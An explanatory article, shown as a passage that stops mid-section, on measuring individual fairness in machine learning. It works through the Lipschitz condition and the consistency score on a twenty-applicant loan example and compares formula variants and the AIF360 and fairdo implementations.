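# Measuring fairness to individuals in machine learning: consistency, the Theil index and the causal discrimination score

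## What fairness to individuals means, and an example to measure it on

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether decisions made by statistical models treat people justly, and how to find and correct those that don't. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and judges in several American states see risk scores from them before sentencing. There is no single accepted definition of a fair model. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) mentions a 2018 conference tutorial with 21 definitions in its title, and the number has grown since.

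Most of these definitions belong to one of two families. Group fairness definitions compare averages, such as acceptance or error rates, between groups of people. Individual fairness definitions compare how single people are treated, most often under the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Three common measures of individual fairness are consistency, the Theil index and the causal discrimination score.

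### Decisions, labels and mistakes

The simplest setting for all three measures is binary classification, which means sorting cases into two classes. For example, a lender's model takes what the lender knows about an applicant, such as income, savings and employment, and predicts 1 for "give the loan" or 0 for "refuse". Each past applicant also has a true label, which is the answer that would have been right, such as 1 for someone who repaid. Developers train the model on some labelled cases and then check its predictions against the labels of others.

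A prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person whom the model accepts although the label is 0, and a false negative is a person whom it rejects although the label is 1. In lending, a false negative is a creditworthy applicant who is denied a loan. Who suffers from a mistake depends on the setting. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pretrial release, where a false positive is a high-risk defendant who goes free. The defendant prefers that outcome, but the public would have preferred an accurate prediction.

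The "true labels" in a dataset can be incomplete or biased. Castelnovo and colleagues point out that a bank learns whether people repay only from those it lent to, so its repayment records leave out everyone it turned away. The labels may also be past decisions. If a bank trains its model on what its loan officers decided, the labels contain whatever prejudice the officers had. Speicher and colleagues, by contrast, assume for their measure that the label is the outcome the person deserves. The meaning of any result calculated from labels depends on which of these descriptions fits the data.

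A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that decisions should not depend on. Fairness through unawareness means deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs so that the model can't use it. This fails when the remaining inputs include a proxy, which is an input that carries information about the protected attribute. Postcodes are the standard example, because people of the same race often live near each other. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, uses this proxy.

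Nobody has to intend this effect. In 2016 Amazon used software to choose which areas of the United States would get free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, yet it left out minority neighbourhoods, often where every surrounding neighbourhood had the service. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) reports that politicians and residents in three states protested and that the company reversed course within days. Proxies can also be much harder to spot than a postcode. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting the relevant fields from his own profile would have hidden very little.

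### Equal rates, unequal treatment

Group fairness is easy to check by comparing rates between groups, but this comparison can miss serious wrongs. Galhotra and colleagues imagine loan software for a population with two races, green and purple. The software gives loans to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants. Both groups have the same acceptance rate, so comparing rates doesn't reveal that the software considers savings only for green applicants.

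Now suppose that each group has a hundred members. The thirty green applicants with the most savings are certain to get a loan. Every purple applicant has a 70% chance of refusal, regardless of savings. A purple applicant could have more savings than anyone else in either group and still be refused, while a green applicant with half as much gets a loan. The purple applicant would have a legitimate complaint, but the two groups' acceptance rates don't show it.

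The cause here could be carelessness, but someone could also exploit the same gap on purpose. Dwork and colleagues describe a decision-maker who fills a group's quota with its unqualified members, expecting their failure to "justify" rejecting the group later.

The purple applicant's complaint shows how the two families differ. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that a failure of individual fairness should always be provable from the treatment of a small, finite set of people. A refused applicant with large savings and an accepted one with small savings are such a set, however the software treats everyone else. No such set can prove that acceptance rates are unequal, because adding or removing other people can make the rates equal again.

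### The Lipschitz condition

To apply the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, we must define who is similar and how alike their treatment must be. Dwork and colleagues defined both, starting with a similarity metric, a rule that gives the distance between two people for one particular decision. The metric might compare ability to repay for a loan, and combine grades and test scores for a university place. The distance d(x, y) between persons x and y is 0 if they are alike in every way that matters to the decision, and in the simplest version it goes up to 1.

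The model, M, may use chance. It assigns to each person a probability for every possible outcome, and the decision is then a draw from those probabilities. Fairness requires that for every two people x and y

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. In words, the difference in the treatment of two people may not exceed the distance between them. With only two outcomes and the most common choice of D, the left side is just the gap between the two chances of acceptance:

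$$|p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x, y).$$

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of a loan, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Applicants at distance 0 must have equal chances, and those at distance 1 can have any chances. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Many later papers multiply the distance by a constant that sets how strict the limit is. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still treat the inequality as the standard formulation of individual fairness.

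Nearly everything depends on the similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, whether imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was among the hardest parts of their framework. Castelnovo and colleagues write that defining similarity on ethical grounds is almost as tricky as defining fairness. Ordinary straight-line distance over all the columns, gender included, is a poor choice, because any model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs will then satisfy the condition, including one that uses gender.

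Even with a well-chosen metric, the condition that similar people receive similar treatment has two peculiarities. First, a rule that treats everyone identically always satisfies it. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, calls one such case "universal rejection": a system advises a college to turn down every applicant, and those who could have succeeded there have good reason to complain. Second, Speicher and colleagues note that the condition ignores which outcome is the good one. If a model satisfies the condition, it still does so after every decision is reversed, even if the only defendants who then go free are those who will break the terms of their release.

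The second peculiarity concerns models that do not use chance. Such a model gives each person a yes or no, so the gap between two people is either 0 or 1. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with savings of at least 10,000 dollars. Two applicants whose savings differ by one cent can then get different answers. Ben-David and colleagues note that where people's characteristics vary continuously, without gaps, the only yes/no rules that meet the condition are those that give everyone the same answer. A lender could meet it by letting the chance of a loan rise gradually with savings, but some applications would then be decided by lottery.

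### From a condition to a measure

If almost every usable model fails the condition, calling a model "unfair" does little to help someone choose between models. Ben-David and colleagues expect perfectly fair models to be out of reach in most real cases, either because the data are noisy or because fairness has to compete with accuracy, privacy and other aims. This raises the question, posed by Speicher and colleagues, of which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair.

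They illustrate it with ten people, five of whom deserve a loan, and two models. The first model refuses two of the five deserving people and accepts two of the five undeserving ones, and the second makes three of each mistake. Both are unfair to individuals, because neither gives the same outcome to everyone who deserves the same outcome. A yes/no test therefore gives the same result for both, though the second is clearly worse. The comparison would be harder if one model refused more of the deserving and the other accepted more of the undeserving, since someone would have to decide how much each kind of mistake counts.

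Group acceptance rates are not enough to make the choice either. The ten people belong to three groups, and the first model accepts half of each. But in one group of four, it refuses the only deserving member and accepts two of the other three.

*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) accordingly marks the Lipschitz condition as not quantitative in a survey table of fairness definitions, and marks the family of inequality measures that includes the Theil index as quantitative. Zhao and Ng also raise a practical problem with enforcing the condition pair by pair, because a few difficult pairs can force large changes to a model and reduce its accuracy. A graded measure avoids this problem.

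The three measures put a number on different things:

- Consistency, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Fair Representations*, compares the prediction for each person with the predictions for the people most similar to that person, and is best at 1.
- The Theil index, which economists devised for incomes and which belongs to the family that Speicher and colleagues applied to algorithms, measures how unequally people benefit from a model's correct and mistaken decisions, and is best at 0.
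- The causal discrimination score, from Galhotra and colleagues, is the share of possible inputs whose decision changes when only the protected attribute changes, and is also best at 0.

The three measures also have different requirements. Consistency requires predictions and a way to tell which individuals are similar. The Theil index requires predictions and true labels, but no similarity metric. The causal discrimination score requires the ability to run the model on altered inputs. An example for all three must therefore include a basis for similarity, true labels, a protected attribute and a proxy for that attribute.

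### Twenty applicants and five rules

Twenty people apply for a loan. Ten belong to group A and ten to group B, and group membership is the protected attribute. Savings come in ten levels, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), and each group has one applicant at each level, so the groups are equally wealthy. Every member of A lives in one postcode and every member of B in another, which makes postcode a perfect proxy for group.

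The recorded labels are good (1) for members of A at savings level 4 or higher, but for members of B only at level 8 or higher. Ten people therefore have good labels, seven in A and three in B. At levels 4 to 7, members of A and B with the same savings have different labels.

That difference has two possible explanations, and the twenty rows of data would look the same under either. The labels may record actual repayment, and members of B with middling savings may really have defaulted more often, perhaps because their jobs were less secure. Or the labels may be the past decisions of loan officers who asked more of B than of A, in which case the label of 0 for the member of B at level 6 is a fact about the officers rather than about that person.

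Five rules decide on the applications.

| Rule | Inputs it reads | Accepts from A | Accepts from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | Group and savings | Levels 4 to 10 | Levels 8 to 10 |
| Single-threshold | Savings | Levels 6 to 10 | Levels 6 to 10 |
| Postcode | Postcode and savings | Levels 4 to 10 | Levels 8 to 10 |
| Accept-all | None | Everyone | Everyone |
| Reject-all | None | No one | No one |

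The label-copying rule makes no mistakes when judged against the labels. The single-threshold rule also grants ten loans but splits them equally between the groups. It makes four mistakes, with false negatives for the members of A at levels 4 and 5 and false positives for the members of B at levels 6 and 7. These are real errors if the labels reflect merit, but two of the four may be corrections if the labels reflect past bias.

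The postcode rule ignores the group column and applies the lower threshold, level 4, to anyone with group A's postcode. It makes the same decision as the label-copying rule for all twenty applicants, and the two would differ only for someone not among them, such as a member of B with A's postcode. The example includes accept-all and reject-all because treating everyone identically always satisfies the Lipschitz condition, even though it makes little sense as lending.

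The condition itself sorts the five rules unhelpfully. Let the distance between two applicants be the difference between their savings levels divided by nine, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Only accept-all and reject-all pass. Single-threshold fails because the applicants at levels 5 and 6 are only one ninth apart and receive opposite decisions. Label-copying and postcode fail because, at level 5, the member of A gets a loan and the member of B does not, although the distance between them is 0. Multiplying every distance by nine would make single-threshold pass, but no multiplier would make the other two pass, since any multiple of zero is zero.

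A different metric reverses these results. Someone who trusts the labels might set the distance between two applicants to 0 if their labels agree and 1 if they don't. Label-copying and postcode then pass. Single-threshold fails because it refuses the member of A at level 5 and accepts the one at level 6, although both have good labels.

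## Consistency: comparing a person's outcome with those of similar people

Consistency is one minus the average gap between each person's prediction and the predictions for their k nearest neighbours, the k most similar people in the data. It takes less computing than the Lipschitz condition, which covers every pair of people, because it compares each person only with these neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) lists the lower computation as one of consistency's advantages.

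### From situation testing to learned representations

The idea of judging a decision by what happened to similar people is older than the consistency measure. In situation testing, investigators send out pairs of applicants who are alike except for, say, their ethnicity, and see whether they get different answers. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted this legal method to records of past decisions. For each person on record, they compared the most similar people, or neighbours, inside a legally protected group with those outside it. If the two groups of neighbours had been treated significantly differently, they labelled the person as discriminated against. They could then train a model on these labels to find where discrimination occurs, or change the suspect decisions before training a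 new decision-maker on them. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) presents a causal version of the method.

The label-copying rule refuses the member of group B at savings level 5. Within one savings level of this applicant, it accepts all three members of A and refuses the other two members of B. Situation testing would flag this case. Consistency pools the five neighbours, three of whom got a different decision from the applicant, which gives a gap of 0.6. It requires no data on group membership, so it also can't distinguish a gap between groups from a gap within one.

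Zemel and colleagues cited the 2011 paper, though only as an example of relabelling training data to make groups equal. They needed a measure for a different purpose. Their method, Learned Fair Representations (LFR), replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to a few "prototypes", which are typical points that the algorithm places among the data. Training has three aims:

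- The two groups should be spread over the prototypes in the same proportions.
- The prototypes should preserve as much as possible of the other information about each person.
- Predictions made from the prototypes should be accurate.

Accuracy and the difference in acceptance rates between groups were easy to check afterwards, but neither shows whether people who were similar before the transformation still get similar predictions after it. Consistency was meant to measure this, though LFR does not optimise consistency directly.

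### Computing the score

An analyst first chooses the features that count towards similarity and a rule for measuring the distance between two people. Zemel and colleagues wrote in their 2013 paper that they searched the full set of examples to find each person's true neighbours as accurately as possible, but the paper gives neither the value of k nor the distance rule. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) attributes to them the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences feature by feature.

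Data that mix numbers and categories need a measure that handles both. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses Gower's similarity, which gives each feature a similarity between 0 and 1 and takes the mean. For a number, the similarity is one minus the ratio of the two people's difference to the feature's range. For a category, it is 1 if the two people match and 0 otherwise. Two applicants with the same type of job who are three savings levels apart on a range of nine have similarities of 1 and 2/3, so their Gower similarity is 5/6. The choice of distance can change the consistency score a great deal.

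The next steps are to find each person's k nearest neighbours, compare predictions and average. If ŷᵢ is the prediction for person i, and N(i) is the set of that person's k neighbours, then the score for n people is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\hat{y}_j\right|.$$

The inner sum divided by k is the neighbours' mean prediction. For yes/no decisions, this is the share of neighbours whom the model accepts. The formula does not use true labels, so a model can be wrong about a whole neighbourhood without lowering its consistency score.

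If savings is the only feature and k is 1, the nearest neighbour of each of the twenty applicants is their "twin", the applicant from the other group with the same savings. The label-copying rule gives twins different decisions at savings levels 4, 5, 6 and 7. Eight people therefore have a gap of 1 and twelve have a gap of 0, so the average gap is 8/20 and the score is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The postcode rule makes the same twenty decisions, so it gets the same score. The other three rules always give twins the same decision and score 1.0.

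With k = 5, the neighbours of most applicants are the twin and the four people one level above or below. (At levels 1 and 10 they are the twin and the four people at the next two levels.)

| Rule | Consistency, k = 1 | Consistency, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Single-threshold | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Postcode | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Accept-all | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reject-all | 1.00 | 1.00 |

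The single-threshold rule now scores slightly lower because it draws a line between levels 5 and 6. Each of the four applicants at those levels has two of their five neighbours on the other side of the line, so each has a gap of 0.4, and the average gap across all applicants is 0.08. Any rule that accepts some people and refuses others has to draw a line somewhere, and a wider neighbourhood includes more people from the other side of it.

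The label-copying rule moves in the opposite direction. A member of A at level 4 still differs from four of five neighbours, but the members of B at that level now differ from only two of five, whereas with k = 1 they differed from their only neighbour. The people at levels 3 and 8, who had no gap before, now have small ones. The gaps total 5.6 over twenty people, or 0.28 each. The rules still rank in the same order here, but the difference between label-copying and single-threshold shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret if it is reported without its k.

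### Three formulas under one name

The formula above is not the one that appeared in 2013. Zemel and colleagues printed

$$1 - \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat{y}_i - \sum_{j\in N(i)}\hat{y}_j\right|,$$

which subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions, undivided, from a single prediction. The division by k comes only afterwards. If a model accepts everyone, each person's gap is |1 − k|, or k − 1. Dividing by k and subtracting from one leaves a score of 1/k. With five neighbours, accept-all scores 0.2 and reject-all scores 1, although both treat everyone identically.

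The mistake affects only accepted people. A refused person's prediction is 0, so dividing before or after the subtraction gives the same result. An accepted person with s accepted neighbours should add a gap of (k − s)/k, but under the printed formula adds |1 − s|/k. With k = 5, an accepted applicant whose neighbours all got loans adds 0.8, while one whose neighbours were all refused adds only 0.2. For accepted people, disagreement with their neighbours therefore mostly raises the consistency score.

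This is almost certainly a slip in the printing, since Zemel and colleagues describe values close to one as a sign that similar inputs get similar treatment. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, mention in a footnote that they fixed "a minor bug" in it. Their version reads

$$1 - \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\left|\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j\right|.$$

One version of consistency compares the person's outcome with each neighbour's separately and averages the differences. Another averages the neighbours' outcomes first and then compares the person's outcome with that mean. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, computes the second version.

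For yes/no decisions the two corrected formulas always agree. Suppose the model refuses someone and accepts three of that person's five neighbours. The separate gaps are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.6, and the gap between 0 and the neighbours' mean is also 0.6. A person's own prediction is always either the lowest or the highest possible value, so any differences from the neighbours are in the same direction, and it doesn't matter whether the averaging comes before or after taking absolute values. With k = 1 the 2013 formula agrees too, since a sum over one neighbour is also a mean.

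The two versions can give different results when predictions are scores or probabilities. Suppose a person has a prediction of 0.5 and two neighbours have predictions of 0 (certain to be refused a loan) and 1 (certain to get one). The neighbours' mean is 0.5, so the mean version finds no gap and treats the person as perfectly consistent, even though the neighbours' predictions are opposite. The *iFair* version measures the gap to each neighbour separately. Both gaps are 0.5, so it finds a gap of 0.5.

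The mean version can never give a lower score than the pairwise version, because differences in opposite directions can cancel in a mean but absolute gaps can't. Zhao and Ng prove a related result for their own score, which measures how far a prediction lies from a local reference prediction. They show that the pairwise gaps in the neighbourhood limit how large this score can be, and so they call local consistency a relaxation of pairwise fairness, not an equivalent. A small pairwise gap guarantees a small gap from the mean, but the pairwise gap can be large even when the gap from the mean is small.

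This matters most for rankings and risk scores. Lahoti and colleagues used consistency to judge scores for job candidates and Airbnb listings, where nearly every prediction is a fraction. Such results measure a different quantity from AIF360's figures, so the two aren't directly comparable. Some papers, such as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, report the average gap without subtracting it from one, so lower is better.

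### What two software libraries compute

Most people who report consistency compute it with a software library, so the library's settings matter as much as the published definition. AIF360's source code uses five neighbours by default. *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of how stakeholders choose between fairness metrics, used the same number. The explanatory text beside AIF360's code still gave the 2013 formula, which sums the neighbours' outcomes, but the code took their mean, so a user who checked a result by hand against that text would have got a different number. AIF360's later documentation gives the mean.

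A smaller Python library, fairdo, also defaults to five neighbours and also cites the 2013 paper, but it averages the pairwise gaps.

| | AIF360 | fairdo |
|---|---|---|
| Default k | 5 | 5 |
| Comparison | With the neighbours' mean | With each neighbour separately |
| Person counts as own neighbour | Yes | No, apart from duplicates |
| Features used for distance | All in the dataset | Whatever the user passes in |

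The third row of the table has the largest effect on the numbers. Both libraries use the neighbour search in the machine-learning package scikit-learn, and both look for each point's neighbours in a dataset that includes the point itself. According to scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* guide, each point's nearest neighbour is then itself, at a distance of zero. fairdo requests one extra neighbour and drops the first. AIF360 keeps all five, so one of the "neighbours" is normally the person being assessed, and the difference in that comparison is always zero.

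Counting a person among their own k nearest neighbours shrinks every gap between that person's outcome and the neighbours' mean by a fixed proportion. Suppose a refused applicant's four nearest neighbours all get loans. The gap should be 1, but including the applicant lowers the mean to 0.8, so the gap is also 0.8. In general, the gap is (k − 1)/k times what it would be with only the k − 1 other people. An AIF360 score of 0.84 at the default setting of k = 5 therefore corresponds to 0.80 with four other people. At k = 1, if no two people have identical features, each person is compared only with themselves and every model scores 1.

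Identical features can also make the score wrong. If savings is the only feature for the twenty applicants, the two twins at each level produce the same query, so the search returns the same record for both. With k = 1 in AIF360, one twin is therefore matched with the other, and the other with itself. The label-copying rule then has four gaps instead of eight and scores 0.8 instead of 0.6. fairdo also gives 0.8, because it drops the same record as "the point itself" for both twins, which is wrong for one of them. Running scikit-learn's search without separate query points gives the correct 0.6, because according to its documentation, the search then doesn't count a point as its own neighbour.

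The score can also depend on how ties between neighbours are broken. At AIF360's default of five neighbours, an applicant in the middle of the savings range is compared with a group made up of the applicant, the twin and three of the four people one level away. Those four are equally close, so the data gives no reason to choose any particular three. According to scikit-learn's guide, when equally distant neighbours have different labels, the result depends on the order of the data, so sorting the table differently could change the score. Exact ties are rare in real datasets with many continuous features but common in datasets made up of a few categories.

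The libraries also differ in how they treat protected attributes. AIF360 measures distance over all the features in its dataset, and its prepared version of the Adult income data includes race and sex. Two people who differ only in sex are then further apart than two identical people, so they are less likely to be compared. fairdo lets the user choose whether to include protected attributes. Lahoti and colleagues removed them before looking for neighbours, because they held that such attributes should not affect how similar two people's qualifications are. That seems the better default for a fairness measure, although proxies such as postcode remain in the data unless someone removes them too.

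### The experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested their method on three datasets:

- The German credit data classify 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks from 20 attributes, with age as the protected attribute.
- The Adult data contain 45,222 people and 14 attributes. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, and gender is the protected attribute.
- The Heritage Health data cover 147,473 patients with 1,157 features each. The task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, with patients over 65 as one group and everyone else as the other.

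The researchers compared LFR with three other methods. The baseline was plain logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. Fair Naive Bayes changes some training labels to remove discrimination before it learns from them. Regularised logistic regression adds a penalty for prejudice during training. For the consistency comparison, the researchers used the settings for each method that gave the smallest difference in acceptance rates between groups on a separate validation set.

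LFR had the highest consistency on all three datasets. Zemel and colleagues thought this was probably because its training rewards prototypes for preserving information about each person, so people who start out close together stay close together. They published the values only as a chart, which makes it hard to judge the size of the advantage or check it against later work. It is also unclear whether their code contained the same error as the printed formula. If it did, the chart would partly reflect how few people each model accepted.

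Lahoti and colleagues repeated part of the comparison six years later, with k = 10, and reported numerical results. Their own method, iFair, also describes people by prototypes, but it is designed to preserve the distances between people on their non-protected attributes rather than to equalise group proportions. They looked for neighbours in the original data and took predictions from the transformed data. This separation is necessary because a method that transforms the data could otherwise change who counts as a person's neighbours.

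Two of their datasets, census income and German credit, come from the same sources as the 2013 datasets. The third, COMPAS, records whether 6,901 criminal defendants reoffended. The table below gives consistency, followed by the AUC in brackets. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

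| Method | COMPAS | Census income | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all data | 0.84 (0.65) | 0.90 (0.77) | 0.78 (0.66) |
| LFR, tuned for AUC | 0.79 (0.59) | 0.90 (0.77) | 0.77 (0.64) |
| LFR, tuned for consistency | 0.97 (0.51) | 1.00 (0.51) | 0.98 (0.51) |
| iFair, tuned for both | 0.89 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) | 0.85 (0.59) |

The iFair row shows the variant that starts with almost no weight on protected attributes. It has higher consistency than plain logistic regression on every dataset, but lower AUC. Lahoti and colleagues regard this as a good compromise. Accuracy fell only slightly on German credit, from 0.74 to 0.73, but on COMPAS it fell from 0.66 to 0.59.

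In 2013, LFR was more consistent than logistic regression on every dataset, but here its advantage depends on the tuning. When the researchers tuned it for AUC, it was no more consistent than logistic regression on census income and slightly less consistent on the other two datasets. When they tuned it for consistency, its consistency was nearly perfect on all three, but its AUC was 0.51, barely better than chance at distinguishing people with different outcomes. Its accuracy on census income was still 0.76, roughly what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

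## What a high consistency score can hide

The LFR models that Lahoti and colleagues tuned for consistency scored between 0.97 and 1.00, although their predictions were barely better than chance. A model can therefore score high for reasons that have little to do with fair treatment. Some of these reasons come from how the analyst chooses to measure distance between individuals, and others from the formula, which ignores the true labels and averages over everyone.

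### The same decisions under different distances

The definition of distance between people determines who is compared with whom. With savings as the only feature, the single-threshold rule scored higher than the label-copying rule at both k = 1 and k = 5. If an analyst adds postcode and weights it heavily, each applicant's nearest neighbours become people from the same group with similar savings, because everyone in a postcode belongs to the same group. The score then no longer includes the comparison between twins that exposed label-copying.

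When k is 2, a person's neighbours are usually the people one level above and one level below. Label-copying sets the cutoff between levels 3 and 4 in group A and between levels 7 and 8 in group B. The four applicants next to these cutoffs each have one neighbour with the opposite decision, which gives them a gap of 0.5. The gaps total 2 over twenty people, so the score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Single-threshold sets the cutoff between levels 5 and 6 in both groups, which also leaves four applicants with a gap of 0.5 and gives the same score. The measure no longer distinguishes a rule with a higher cutoff for group B from one with the same cutoff for everybody.

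Changing only the distance can even reverse the order, as the next table shows with k still at 9. In the postcode row, an applicant's neighbours are the nine other members of the same group. In the label row, they are the nine others with the same recorded label.

| Feature with most weight | Label-copying | Single-threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Postcode | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Recorded label | 1.00 | 0.64 |

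A rule that copies the recorded labels gets a perfect consistency score if people count as similar only when their labels match. That definition of similarity has some merit if the labels record whether borrowers repaid their loans. But if they record the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, the score measures how closely the rule copies the officers' prejudice.

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, examines how such choices affect the Lipschitz condition. Räz uses "gerrymandering" to mean changes that leave one fairness measure intact while making another worse. Suppose the features include something unique to each person, such as a DNA sequence, a fingerprint or a face photograph, and the distance between any two different people is 1. Two people's chances of acceptance can't differ by more than 1, so every model satisfies the condition. If the distance between any two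 people is 0, only models that give everyone the same chance satisfy it. Real metrics fall between these extremes, but the condition gets weaker as the metric puts more weight on features that set individuals apart.

Räz also considers using the labels to define who is alike. Under what Räz calls absolute individual fairness, two people with the same chances of each true label must have the same chances of each prediction. This requirement rules out very little when the records are detailed, because hardly any two people then have exactly the same chances of each true label.

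Consistency doesn't become empty in this way, because it uses only the order of the distances and always finds k neighbours. If everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, all the candidates tie and the order of the rows in the dataset determines the neighbours, so the score is arbitrary but not automatically perfect. Someone trying to inflate the score would do better to weight the distance towards a feature that correlates with the model's decisions, as the label does in the table.

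### Where a justified distance could come from

One reply is that the analyst should have to take the distance from a defensible source rather than choose it freely. Metric learning tries to estimate it from human judgements or from data. Fleisher describes two attempts. Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) builds a metric from human arbiters' judgements of whether individuals are similar in the relevant respects. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), use human feedback, hand-picked groups of similar training examples, or invented examples that should get the same treatment as real ones. These researchers hope that people recognise unfairness when they see it, even if they can't state a theory of it.

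Fleisher finds the idea promising but doubts that it can stand alone. Averaging many judgements removes most of the arbiters' random errors, but it preserves any bias they share, and that bias then affects every later test that uses the metric. For example, a panel that unconsciously regards members of B as less reliable might judge a member of B at savings level 8 to be similar to a member of A at level 4. By that metric, label-copying applies the same threshold to everybody. Fleisher proposes combining any learned metric with comparisons between groups, which can reveal a bias that shows up only in the aggregate.

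An analyst can also derive a metric from data without any arbiters. Before measuring distances, Zhao and Ng compute the average features of each protected group, find the directions in which the groups differ, and remove those directions from everyone's record. The twenty applicants' groups have the same average savings and differ only in postcode, so the procedure would remove postcode, however heavily the analyst had weighted it, and twins would be neighbours again. But if members of A were also richer on average, the direction would mix postcode with savings, and the procedure would remove some information about savings too. Whether it should depends on why A is richer and on what a bank may fairly hold against a poorer applicant.

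Fleisher argues that no method can avoid questions of this kind, and gives the example of two university admissions systems that use race. One system learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. It predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other learned from a university that adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, to allow for unequal access to preparation and possible bias in the test. For each system, someone could build a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. The second system's metric would count a white applicant with 1400 points and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar.

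The biased panel's metric has the same form as this one, since both shift one group's scores before comparing. We can distinguish a prejudice from a correction only by making a moral judgement about the reasons for the shift. Fleisher concludes that "treat similar people similarly" can't define fairness, because deciding who is similar requires already knowing what is fair. Defenders can answer that a metric is still a useful way to collect such judgements. Once people have made them, they can use the condition to check thousands of cases and find violations that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Fleisher accepts this answer for tasks where a coherent metric exists.

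Fleisher argues that for some tasks none does. An admissions committee compares Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, while Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable, since twenty points are hardly enough to decide between community service and scientific talent.

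If we measure each candidate's distance from an ideal applicant, the committee's indecision implies that Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire was before the retake, and as far as Claire is now. But the retake clearly improved Claire's application, so it must have brought her closer to the ideal. No set of numbers satisfies all three statements. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale can measure them, as in this case.

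Fleisher suggests that individual fairness could use a partial ranking of similarity instead of numbers, though this would weaken its constraints. Consistency already requires only the order of the neighbours, not a full metric. But if a partial ranking leaves Bridget and Claire unordered, it can't determine which of them takes the last of the k places. The problem is worse for admissions, which serve several values at once, than for a loan that depends only on ability to repay.

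### Constant rules and reversed rules

Even an ideal metric would not help with constant rules, because accepting everyone or rejecting everyone scores 1.00 under every distance and every k. Fleisher's case of universal rejection is one example. In another, closer to practice, a system gives similar defendants similar risk scores, and its makers then raise every score by the same large amount. This rates every defendant as more dangerous for no reason, but the differences between their scores stay the same, so the Lipschitz condition and the consistency score are unaffected.

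One could reply that these cases are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher rejects this reply because nobody would think that a refused applicant who complained of unfairness was misusing the word. A notion of fairness that allowed plainly wrong decisions would also be less useful for making machine learning more ethical. Räz replies instead that universal rejection need not be discrimination, which requires that members of a socially salient group do worse than others because of their membership. Universal rejection is also bad for any institution that has to accept a certain share of applicants.

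The cost of accepting or rejecting everyone would deter a college, but a training procedure that rewards only consistency doesn't account for it. The LFR models tuned for consistency seem to have drifted towards constant predictions for this reason. Comparing acceptance rates between groups would not reveal the problem either, since a constant rule gives every group the same rate. Checking accuracy would reveal it, because accepting all twenty applicants produces ten mistakes, as does rejecting them all.

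Reversing every decision also leaves the score unchanged. If a person's prediction changes from ŷ to 1 − ŷ, and the neighbours' mean changes from m to 1 − m, the gap is

$$|(1-\hat{y})-(1-m)| = |\hat{y}-m|,$$

the same as before. A reversed single-threshold rule would lend only to applicants at savings levels 1 to 5 and refuse the wealthier half of each group. It would make sixteen mistakes. With savings as the only feature and k = 5, it would still score 0.92, well above the 0.72 of the label-copying rule, which makes none.

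For the same reason, a person's gap doesn't indicate whether that person gained or lost. Under label-copying with k = 5, the four members of A at levels 4 to 7 get loans and the four members of B at those levels don't, but the gaps total 2.4 for each set of four.

### Targeted changes to scores

A complete reversal would ruin a model's accuracy, so Räz looks for smaller changes that satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still hurt a chosen group. One of them, a local contraction, maps every score in a range to a single value.

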